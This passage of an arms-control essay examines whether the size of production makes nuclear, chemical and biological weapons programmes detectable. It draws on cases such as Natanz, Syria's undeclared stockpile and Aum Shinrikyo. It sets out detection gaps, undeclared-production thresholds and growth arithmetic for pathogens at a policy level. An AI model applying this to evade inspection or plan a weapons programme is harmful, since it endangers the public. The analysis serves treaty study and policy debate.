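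Large declared reprocessing plants are easy for inspectors to see, but their size can make diversion harder to detect, because measurements are never exact. Cochran puts the unexplained difference between what enters such a plant and what leaves it at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, could therefore have 4 to 8 kg of plutonium a year that nobody can account for. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and there a state could remove a significant quantity, enough for a bomb, in a month or two and hide the loss within the measurement error.

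A lower significant quantity would make this worse for the IAEA. Cochran and Paine imagine a fuel factory where 15 kg of plutonium a year seems to get stuck in the equipment, and the stuck material can be measured to within 10%. The uncertainty takes about five years to approach 8 kg, but it passes 1 kg in the first year. Inspectors would then have to ask the owner to stop work and clean out the lines.

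### What inspectors missed

Governments and inspectors have tested the scale argument mostly by failing to find things. Five cases matter most.

| Site | What stayed hidden | For how long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment with electromagnets and later with centrifuges | Most of the 1980s, until 1991 | Inspections that Iraq had to accept after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | A centrifuge programme dating from 1987, and a large plant under construction | About 15 years for the programme, about two for the plant | An Iranian opposition group, in August 2002 |
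| Fordow, Iran | An enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom | At least two years | Western intelligence agencies, which went public in September 2009 |
| Eastern Syria | A nearly finished reactor suited to making plutonium | About six years | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | A plant with about 2,000 centrifuges | Up to a year and a half | North Korea itself, which showed it to American scientists in November 2010 |

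Iraq is a difficult case for premise 3. Its electromagnetic plants were large and used a lot of power, yet American aircraft bombed one of them during the war without knowing what it was for. Analysts were not looking for electromagnetic enrichment because the United States had abandoned it decades earlier. The consultants of 1946 had warned of this problem. The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites throughout and found nothing wrong. The Additional Protocol followed only in 1997.

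In Iran, the physical plant was arguably easier to find than an undeclared import of uranium compounds. According to New Paradigms Forum, a policy website, Iran imported the compounds in 1991 and did not tell the IAEA until 26 February 2003. Supply-chain monitoring is supposed to catch transfers between countries, but this one was missing from the agency's records for almost twelve years. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to declare the Natanz plant until shortly before uranium arrived there. Inspectors who visited after the disclosure found traces of highly enriched uranium and evidence of experiments that Iran should have reported.

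Fordow, an enrichment plant meant for about 3,000 centrifuges, is the best example of timely detection. Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently because it knew that others had found it, and the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery four days later. Iran did not begin enriching there until December 2011, so governments had more than two years to respond.

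The Syrian reactor never ran, so it gave off no heat, and its builders had enclosed it in a plain building without the features that analysts look for. By most accounts, Israel became certain it was a reactor only when it obtained photographs from inside. The IAEA concluded only in May 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. A reactor that is obvious in operation may thus be hard to identify during construction, which matters if governments want to act before it contains radioactive fuel.

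North Korea is the most worrying of the five. Satellites regularly photographed its well-known Yongbyon site. Yet after expelling the last inspectors in April 2009, North Korea installed some 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building there, apparently without any outsider being sure of it. In 2018 independent analysts publicly identified a second suspected enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in a building that may have been about 15 years old by then. American intelligence had reportedly known about it for some time. North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, so these were failures of remote observation more than of safeguards.

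In these cases, satellite images and air samples never revealed a secret plant to the public on their own. People usually supplied the decisive information. The National Research Council regards human sources as the surest way to find a hidden stock of weapons or material. Kemp similarly argues that production takes many people and a lot of time, which gives traditional intelligence some chance of detecting it. Scale probably helps observers, but partly because a large programme has more people who might talk. Observers can rely on that less than on a heat signature, particularly in a closed country.

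The five cases also come from states that built more than the minimum. Fordow was designed for nearly three times as many machines as the one-bomb plant calculated above, and Natanz for many times as many. A state that built one small plant to make only a bomb or two might go undiscovered, and so be missing from any such list.

### Has the centrifuge defeated the argument?

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. It concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control, and that a secret programme would be enormously difficult to detect. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the work, Kemp says that the technological barrier slowly disappeared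 in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp argues that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb and less to the equipment they can buy.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of the 20 countries in the study developed enrichment without outside help, and thinks Kemp's conclusion deserves serious debate. But he adds that supply controls can still slow a programme down and limit the quality of its centrifuges. A state with worse centrifuges needs a larger plant or more time to produce the same amount of enriched uranium.

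The other seven countries are not a random sample either. Pakistan built on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European company, and Khan's network later sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. Such purchases can expose a buyer's programme. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its programme two months later. The states most likely to alarm their neighbours may also be those that most need outside help. Kemp accepts part of this, naming Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions.

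Tracking uranium feed offers a further check, since even the smallest enrichment plant needs it, but the rules have gaps. According to the IAEA's glossary, full safeguards under the standard agreement begin only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. They therefore do not cover mines and ore-processing plants, although the Additional Protocol requires states to report on these. The significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, but the worked example needed only 6, so less than one significant quantity could be enough for a bomb.

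In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant and laboratories analyse the particles. Miller, as quoted by Cochran, says that confidence in detecting illicit highly enriched uranium at declared plants has improved dramatically since the IAEA made sampling a standard tool in 1995. Particles are hard to contain, and the analysis is very precise. But sampling does not reveal whether a plant has made more low-enriched uranium than its owner reported, and that surplus could feed a smaller plant elsewhere.

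Sampling is much less effective for finding a secret plant. Centrifuges operate under vacuum, so air mostly leaks in and little uranium leaks out. The Office of Technology Assessment was hopeful about such methods in 1995, but *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), also by Kemp, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system. It attributes this to cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and the ease of countermeasures, and it expects long-term verification to rely on other methods. Kemp has since proposed cheap, sealed stations that would detect a dust produced only by uranium processing. If a station detected the dust, weather data could narrow the source to a few buildings, which inspectors could then ask to enter.

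Sampling is valuable once inspectors have a suspicion and a right of access, but for now someone has to point them to the right building. Kemp noted in 2018 that the IAEA had used its wider powers in Iran for at least 60 visits to places outside the declared programme. Sampling and supply controls together make a secret centrifuge plant riskier and slower to build, but they don't make it as visible as a 44-acre factory.

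Kemp's history suggests that restraint, rather than these substitutes, explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building a bomb. Many did not want to lose good relations with the United States and other countries, and some seem to have been satisfied with having the option to build one. Their restraint is reassuring, but it provides little evidence that inspectors would have found a secret plant if one of them had built it.

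## Why a chemical arsenal needs industrial supplies

A centrifuge plant that makes one bomb a year can fit in a cafeteria because a bomb needs so little uranium. An army needs far more material to fight with chemical weapons. Tucker puts the militarily significant quantity at 80 to 1,000 tonnes of agent, depending on its type and lethality. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA counts as significant.

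### Why armies need tonnes

Poison gas is an inefficient battlefield weapon because it drifts and thins out, most of it never reaches anyone, and soldiers can put on masks. The armies of the First World War released more than 100,000 tonnes of it, yet gas caused only about one in a hundred military deaths. Later arsenals were also huge. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, 72,304 tonnes according to Indian Chemical News. Tucker's range is modest by comparison, but it is one analyst's estimate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no official counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity, since it bans chemical weapons in any amount.

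A chemical plant uses precursors in proportion to its output, so a state that wants an arsenal has to buy or make them by the tonne. In this respect, the argument from scale is stronger for chemical weapons than for enrichment. Better machines made enrichment plants smaller, and a better chemical plant may be smaller too, but it would still need nearly the same tonnage of supplies for the same output. Tucker adds that chemical agents come from a limited number of precursors, and that a state must either store its arsenal in multi-tonne quantities or make it in bulk before using it. Outsiders can therefore look for orders, shipments and stores as well as a factory.

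However, 80 tonnes is very little for the chemical industry. When a site declares its output of certain bulk chemicals, it reports a range instead of an exact figure, and the highest range is "above 100,000 tonnes". The lower end of Tucker's estimate is less than 0.1% of the output of a site in that range, so losing that much would probably not move the site into a different one. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large reprocessing plants. Premise 2 holds for a chemical arsenal, but premise 3 holds only if the arsenal's supplies stand out from ordinary trade.

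### How the convention sets its thresholds

The convention deals with this by setting stricter limits on the chemicals closest to a weapon. Besides the three schedules, it has a fourth class for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals not listed in any of them. The figures below come from copies of the treaty text published by the OPCW and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Class | Peaceful use | Declaration threshold, per year | Inspection threshold, per year |
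|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | 100 g, for research or medical work | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemicals | Limited | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Limited | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Limited | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Ordinary industry | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

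The declaration threshold at the bottom of the table is two million times the one at the top. According to India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC, the inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold. For Schedule 3, the ratio is closer to seven.

A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. One tonne is a little over 1% of Tucker's lower figure, so no state can lawfully keep a stock large enough to matter to an army. By contrast, a state may lawfully hold enriched uranium that brings it most of the way to a nuclear bomb.

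A site can make up to 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year without declaring it, compared with one tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor. Thirty tonnes is more than a third of Tucker's lower figure. But states report national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, including how much they trade with each partner. A mismatch between an exporter's figures and an importer's could reveal a missing shipment, even if no inspector ever visited the plant.

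The rule for unscheduled chemicals exists because the plants that make them may be versatile enough to produce toxic chemicals or precursors instead, not because governments fear the products themselves. Its thresholds therefore serve as a rough measure of capacity, which makes this the part of the convention most like the scale test.

### Inspecting a dual-use industry

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 facilities, 10 Schedule 3 facilities and 130 plants making unscheduled chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but its then head, Fernando Arias, warned in March that insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries might make this impossible.

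Inspections are lighter for chemicals that are further from being usable as weapons. Inspections of Schedule 1 facilities have no time limit. Inspections of Schedule 2 sites can last up to 96 hours and require at least 48 hours' notice. Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and ordinary organic chemical plants can last up to 24 hours and require at least five days' notice, and inspectors can see the records there only if they and the host government agree that this would help.

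The convention also limits inspections of Schedule 3 sites and ordinary organic plants. Each year, a country can receive at most three plus 5% of the combined number of such sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 of these sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. If it has 1,000, the limit is 20, so the average site would wait at least 50 years for a visit. In Britain, Schedule 1 sites receive an inspection every two to three years on average, and Schedule 2 sites every three to four, according to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

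This system may deter a firm or government from misusing a declared plant, since the OPCW chooses which sites to inspect partly at random. It is much less likely to catch one that misuses a plant anyway, and it does not cover undeclared plants.

Premise 4 is stronger once inspectors are inside a site. Tucker notes that analysts can reliably identify known chemical agents, and that nerve and blister agents break down into distinctive substances that can persist for weeks and sometimes years. A nerve-agent plant is also difficult to clean completely. Distinguishability here depends largely on access, and the convention's main means of access to an undeclared site is the challenge inspection.

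No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government's guide, although Britain and some other countries have held practice exercises with the OPCW. A government that asked for an inspection and found nothing would have made a serious accusation without proof, and it might have to reveal how it came to suspect the site. Perhaps the possibility of an inspection has deterred cheating, but a deterrent that nobody has used in almost 30 years must have lost some of its force. Tucker's case for combining declarations with challenge inspections relied on that deterrent.

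After allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war, Arias told governments that the OPCW's secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative, so any action was up to them.

### What Syria declared and what it kept

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, that killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them precursors. This exceeds the top of Tucker's range, though a tonne of precursor is not equivalent to a tonne of agent. Outsiders already had a good idea of the total, because the French government had published an intelligence estimate of more than 1,000 tonnes earlier that month.

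The large, visible parts of Syria's programme are gone. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. If the convention covered only factories and bulk stocks, Syria would be one of its clearest successes.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Inspectors have identified 26 issues with it since 2014 and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve what the OPCW calls large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, the government of Bashar al-Assad used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

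Inspectors therefore knew early on that something was missing, but they could not find it while Assad remained in power. The convention's parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but the missing weapons were still not found. No state requested a challenge inspection, perhaps partly because the OPCW's 2013 decision on Syria already allowed inspectors to visit sites that other states named.

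The evidence came after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors visit sites, and former weapons experts have given interviews. The OPCW now lists more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme, beyond the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014.

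Inspectors in Syria have lost track of possible chemical weapons even with a cooperative government. In August 2025, former experts told them about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the government to leave the cylinders in place, but security problems delayed the inspectors' visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

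The scale test applies much less to storing a weapon than to making one, as Syria shows. A state needs industrial supplies to fill an arsenal, but a few dozen finished bombs take up no more room than ordinary ones and can be kept in the same kind of military store. Nobody yet knows how much Syria kept. France told the UN Security Council in June that the discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). If the hidden stock proves to have been tens of tonnes, Syria will have concealed close to the amount that Tucker considers militarily significant, and done so for a decade under unusually close scrutiny.

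Syria also used weapons that required no arsenal. Flatoff cites a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. Industry uses chlorine everywhere, and none of the schedules list it. In January 2026 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. One cylinder was enough to attack the people sheltering there, though it was insignificant in the war as a whole.

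### Terrorists and assassins

Q depends on what the user wants to achieve. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo tried to make sarin at two very different scales. It built a dedicated plant in the village of Kamikuishiki, reportedly to produce about 70 tonnes, which is close to Tucker's lower figure for an army. The plant never worked as intended, and neighbours complained of fumes. On New Year's Day 1995, a national newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces of sarin in the soil nearby. The group then got rid of most of its stock and stopped work at the plant.

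On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released a few kilograms of impure sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the group's compound two days later.

Aum's attempt to produce chemical weapons at army scale roughly fit the argument from scale, since it involved a large site, noticeable emissions and a suspicion that reached the authorities. But the attack used less than a ten-thousandth of the amount the group had planned to make, and nobody detected the production of that smaller amount in time. Aum's history gives some reason to doubt that a small group could secretly build a full arsenal, although it was one group and its chemists had serious technical problems. The convention was not yet in force, but its inspectors would probably have made little difference, because they check what states declare, and the convention makes each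 state responsible for policing people on its own territory.

An assassin needs even less. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. In 2020 a Novichok agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived.

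No declaration threshold could reveal an amount that fits in a perfume bottle. Research laboratories that make less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year do not have to declare the work, and a state may lawfully hold up to a tonne for protective research. A few grams could come from a lawful stock without any new production. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, so states now have to declare larger amounts of them, but this does not make an assassin's supply easier to detect.

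Such killings still violate the convention. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from the body of Navalny, who had died in prison in 2024, contained the toxin epibatidine. Arias replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. The ban therefore covers much more than the inspections do. For attacks this small, governments rely on intelligence and police work beforehand, and on laboratory analysis afterwards to identify the poison and perhaps the culprit. The OPCW's only standing team for identifying perpetrators covers Syria.

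A treaty meant to stop armies from stockpiling gas can still work despite this gap, since a few grams will not decide a war. But for a government more worried about terrorism or assassination, Q is so small that premise 2 fails.

### Automated laboratories

The convention's inspection system is also based on the assumption that weapons work will look roughly as it has in the past. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers questions that assumption because AI can be combined with automated laboratories that people operate remotely. These laboratories are still mainly used in advanced research, but they are becoming more modular and easier to buy or use. The group warns that less reliance on human expertise, together with remote access, "could alter traditional indicators of chemical weapons-relevant activity". It recommends that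 the OPCW track the technology, consult its developers and learn to assess the risks itself.

If work moves between remotely operated sites, inspectors may find it harder to tell who is responsible for it and which buildings matter. The work may also involve fewer skilled people, and so fewer potential informants like those who exposed several secret nuclear programmes. But even with automation, an army would still need tonnes of precursors, so supply records would probably remain useful even if the plant became harder to recognise. Automation matters more for small quantities, where supplies were never a reliable warning.

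The working group also expects AI to help design or modify toxic chemicals, including ones not listed in the schedules. The convention's general ban would cover these unlisted chemicals, but the declaration thresholds for scheduled chemicals would not. The group also thinks AI could help inspectors find inconsistencies in declarations and analyse satellite images when they prepare for a mission. Both uses could help inspectors get more from 200 inspections a year, though an undeclared store like those in Syria may not show up in either the declarations or the images.

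## Why pathogens need no large plant

Biological agents need no specialised precursors, whereas an army that wants chemical weapons has to find tonnes of them. A microbe copies itself using ordinary nutrients, so a tiny sample can grow to whatever amount the equipment will hold. Scale is therefore a much weaker check on pathogens than on uranium or nerve agents, although the best-known secret biological programmes, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, did build large plants.

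### What growth does to the formula

The relation n = Q / (r × T) assumes that every machine adds the same amount each month, as centrifuges do. In a growing culture the existing stock does the producing, so output rises with the amount already there. If the culture starts from a seed S and doubles once in every period d, then after a time t it has grown to

M = S × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

and it reaches Q after

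T = d × log<sub>2</sub>(Q / S)

Neither n nor r appears here. The seed's size appears only inside the logarithm, so it hardly matters. A seed one millionth the size of Q needs about 20 doublings to reach Q, and a seed a thousand times smaller needs only about ten more.

No culture can double forever, because it runs out of nutrients and room. A state that wants a large amount has to fill many vessels, or a few repeatedly. The original relation then applies again, with r as the average output of one vessel. So equipment, rather than the starting stock, limits a biological programme. Nutrients limit it only in principle, since they are ordinary commercial goods.

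Growth undermines two of the tools that inspectors use elsewhere. One is a ceiling on what a state may hold. The chemical convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 agents keeps a state far short of an arsenal, but a state that holds 1% of Q as a live culture can reach Q in about seven doublings. Tucker concluded that absolute ceilings on biological agents were not technically feasible, either for countries or for single facilities. Governments could not set the ceiling at zero either, because vaccine makers and medical laboratories need these organisms, and many of them occur in nature.

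The other tool is material accounting, in which IAEA inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. This works for uranium because the plant neither creates nor destroys it, so any missing material must have gone somewhere. But a live culture can grow back to its former size after someone takes a sample, leaving no shortfall for inspectors to find. Measurement error limits accounting at a large reprocessing plant, but even perfect measurement would not help much with a pathogen.

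### Kilograms, a warehouse and a few weeks

Tucker's estimates for biological agents are below, next to the chemical estimates and the nuclear figures worked out earlier.

| | Fissile material for one bomb | Chemical arsenal | Biological agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 80 to 1,000 tonnes | Kilograms to tens of kilograms |
| Size of plant | About 540 square metres of older centrifuges, or a 25-megawatt reactor | A fairly large industrial site | A small warehouse |
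| Production time | A year in the worked examples | Long enough to build up a stock before use | Days or weeks |

The biological quantity is thousands of times smaller than the chemical one but about the same as the nuclear one, so low weight alone doesn't explain why pathogens need no large plant. An enrichment plant must perform about 200 separative work units (SWU) for every kilogram of bomb-grade uranium it produces from natural uranium. Growing microbes requires no comparable work.

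The production time is also a problem for premise 5, which requires detection before Q is ready. The IAEA's shortest detection goal is a month, and a biological producer might finish before then. Breakout could even begin at a site that inspectors have already approved. Tucker notes that vaccine plants may have a latent capacity to make weapons agents in wartime.

A pathogen plant is also hard to recognise because ordinary industry uses similar equipment. According to Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, governments once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also be used to grow pathogens. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe cite fermenters as an example of equipment whose purpose is hard to judge.

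Tucker's figures are one analyst's estimates from the 1990s, and they cover making an agent, which is only part of making a weapon. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. Aum Shinrikyo's history supports this. Before its sarin attacks, the group tried to make biological weapons in ordinary buildings in and around Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials came to ask about it, but the plant was small enough that nobody worked out what the group was doing. The weapons failed for reasons other than detection, and as far as anyone knows, the group's releases harmed no one.

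### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme is odd if a few kilograms of agent are enough. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary governments, and it was expanding its weapons work when the treaty came into force in 1975. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines. By most estimates the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. A standby factory at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, was designed to make about 300 tonnes of agent within a year of mobilisation.

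American officials suspected several Soviet sites by the mid-1970s, partly because of satellite photographs, but could not prove anything. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Even this did not settle the matter, because Moscow blamed contaminated meat and some eminent American scientists found that explanation plausible.

Western governments learned the extent of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts toured four of the organisation's sites in January 1991. They saw much that suggested weapons work, but their hosts offered peaceful explanations. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In 1994 a team of American and Russian researchers showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind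 of the plant on the same day. By then Russia had agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits lapsed within a few years, and outsiders never saw the main military laboratories.

The Soviet programme therefore passed the scale test, since its plants were large enough for satellites to see. It went unproved because observers could not tell what the plants were for (premise 4). The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case is weak evidence of how well inspection would work.

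Iraq is a better test because, after the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave its inspectors there much stronger powers than any treaty provides. Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, stood in the desert southwest of Baghdad. The American-led coalition had not bombed the plant because it had not known about it. Iraq told the inspectors that the plant made animal feed. They visited in 1991 and thought some features strange for a feed plant, such as the wide spacing of the buildings, but for almost four years they could not show that it was anything else.

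The inspectors finally made progress by tracking supplies. Records from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing microbes than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Officials claimed that provincial hospitals had lost it in riots. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk, but it did not admit to filling weapons with them until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

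This is an important exception to the claim that material accounting cannot work for pathogens. But the missing supplies amounted to tonnes because Iraq had made tens of thousands of litres of agent. The inspectors could also demand records that the Biological Weapons Convention does not require any government to provide. A programme making only Tucker's tens of kilograms would leave a much smaller gap in the import figures, and probably nobody would be looking for it.

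Both governments evidently thought that fighting a war with biological weapons took much more than Tucker's minimum. Much of any agent released over a battlefield or city never reaches anyone, and military planners will want reserves. For a state that wants such an arsenal, premise 2 may be roughly true.

### Small amounts

The argument from scale is much weaker against smaller programmes. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that an American defence agency had built a small working plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial purchases, partly to learn whether such a project would attract attention. The plant made only harmless microbes, and the purchases reportedly went unnoticed. This was a single trial by a government with no reason to fear its own police, but it is about as direct a test of premise 3 as anyone has published.

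Later that month somebody began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A later review found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack needed no secret plant, because it began with a stock that the laboratory held lawfully for defensive research.

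With a contagious agent, the people it infects do some of the multiplying. Q could then be far below Tucker's kilograms, and n would have almost no meaning. An army has good reason to avoid such a weapon because the disease could spread to its own country. That risk might not deter a group that did not care who died, or a government that believed it could protect its own population. The Soviet programme included work on contagious diseases, so the danger to the attacker has not always ruled them out.

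### Toxins under both treaties

Toxins are poisons that living things produce. They can be at least as potent as the strongest chemical agents, but they do not reproduce, so they fall between chemical agents and pathogens. Both conventions ban them as weapons. The chemical convention lists two, ricin and saxitoxin, in Schedule 1, so the 100 g declaration threshold and the one-tonne national limit apply to them. Most other toxins are on no schedule, so only the general bans cover them. Epibatidine, the poison reported in the Navalny samples, occurs naturally in certain frogs, so it counts as both a toxin and a toxic chemical.

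A limit on holdings makes more sense for a toxin than for a microbe, because toxins don't reproduce and a stock can't regrow to replace a missing gram. But a tonne of a very potent toxin is far more useful to an attacker than a tonne of nerve agent, so a limit designed for chemical arsenals is loose for toxins. Tucker points out that a few toxins also have medical uses and that researchers use several others as laboratory tools. An outright ban would therefore interfere with medicine and research, which is much less true of a ban on sarin.

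### From VEREX to the 2001 protocol

Governments began to examine verification seriously in 1991, when the convention's parties set up a group of government experts known as VEREX. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, some used from a distance and others requiring access to a site. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some, especially in combination, could make activities more transparent and increase confidence in compliance.

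A special conference in September 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a 210-page compromise text in 2001. According to Tucker, it had three main elements:

- Each state would have to declare facilities and activities that it could misuse.
- Inspectors would make routine visits to declared facilities without needing any evidence of a violation.
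- A state could request a short-notice investigation of a suspect site, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

The drafters wanted to make cheating more complicated, and so less attractive. They did not expect to detect violations as reliably as nuclear or chemical inspectors do.

The new Bush administration reviewed the text and found 37 serious problems. In July 2001 the United States told the other negotiators that it would not support the draft and that further changes could not save it. American officials concluded that the protocol would put biodefence research and trade secrets at risk without stopping a determined state from acquiring weapons. Other governments thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. Adoption required all 56 participating countries to agree, and Tóth saw little point in going on without the United States, which had one of the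 world's largest biotechnology industries. At the convention's review conference that winter, the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate. The chairman suspended the conference for a year to save it from outright failure.

### Whether physics or politics sank the protocol

The United States objected to the protocol partly because a pathogen plant can be small and easy to disguise. A protocol that could not reliably find such a plant would give honest states limited reassurance. Like Tucker, the drafters hoped that declarations and challenge inspections together would deter cheating, and they had not promised reliable detection. Governments' failure to use challenge inspections under the chemical convention weakens the case for deterrence.

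The remaining objections concerned what honest states would have to reveal. Tucker observes that few chemical products are highly proprietary, whereas biotechnology companies have large sums at stake in engineered organisms and manufacturing methods that a visitor might copy. The United States also had secret biodefence work to protect, including the Nevada plant. It considered that project legal, but foreign inspectors might well have disagreed. In a separate dispute over trade, some developing countries wanted easier access to biotechnology in return for accepting inspections.

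These political objections depended partly on scale. Inspectors can concentrate on a modest number of sites if a significant quantity takes a reactor or a chemical works, but if a small warehouse is enough, they have to be able to enter a great many laboratories and factories, nearly all of them doing legitimate work. The smaller the plant, the more secrets honest states have to expose for each violation that inspectors might find. Small scale therefore helped make the protocol politically hard to accept as well as technically weak, although a government less worried about its biodefence programme might have accepted it.

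### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, the parties did not negotiate on verification again. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The new group operates by consensus, as the Ad Hoc Group did. The parties hoped it would finish before the end of 2025.

That September, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". According to Fluegel, some specialists increasingly believe that true verification is impossible, and none expects AI alone to provide it. But Fluegel argues that the parties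 should use the speech to draw a reluctant American government back into the talks, whatever the proposal's technical merits.

Little of substance followed. The United States published no plan and submitted no working paper, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said only that AI might eventually support verification, without explaining how.

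Software that monitors supply chains might detect a discrepancy like Iraq's much sooner than people did. But it would need trade records, which the convention does not require states to supply. A small plant that makes ordinary purchases may also leave too little trace in those records for people or software to detect.

The working group missed its target and ended 2025 without a final report. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman circulated that October, shows how modest the aims had become. It would set up another working group to develop verification measures, including mandatory declarations, site visits and ways to investigate allegations, and to consider whether the convention needs its own agency, but it proposes no inspections. The convention's support office would grow from three permanent posts and one temporary post to seven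 posts, still a tiny staff compared with the IAEA's inspectorate.

In August 2026 delegates settled most of what the new group would discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, they accepted a Dutch compromise covering prohibited activities, equipment and means of delivery, as well as agents and toxins, "including quantities". The convention bans quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the group would have to discuss how much is too much. That question has no obvious answer for pathogens, because they multiply. Delegates had not agreed whether new measures could be legally binding, a phrase the United States had questioned.

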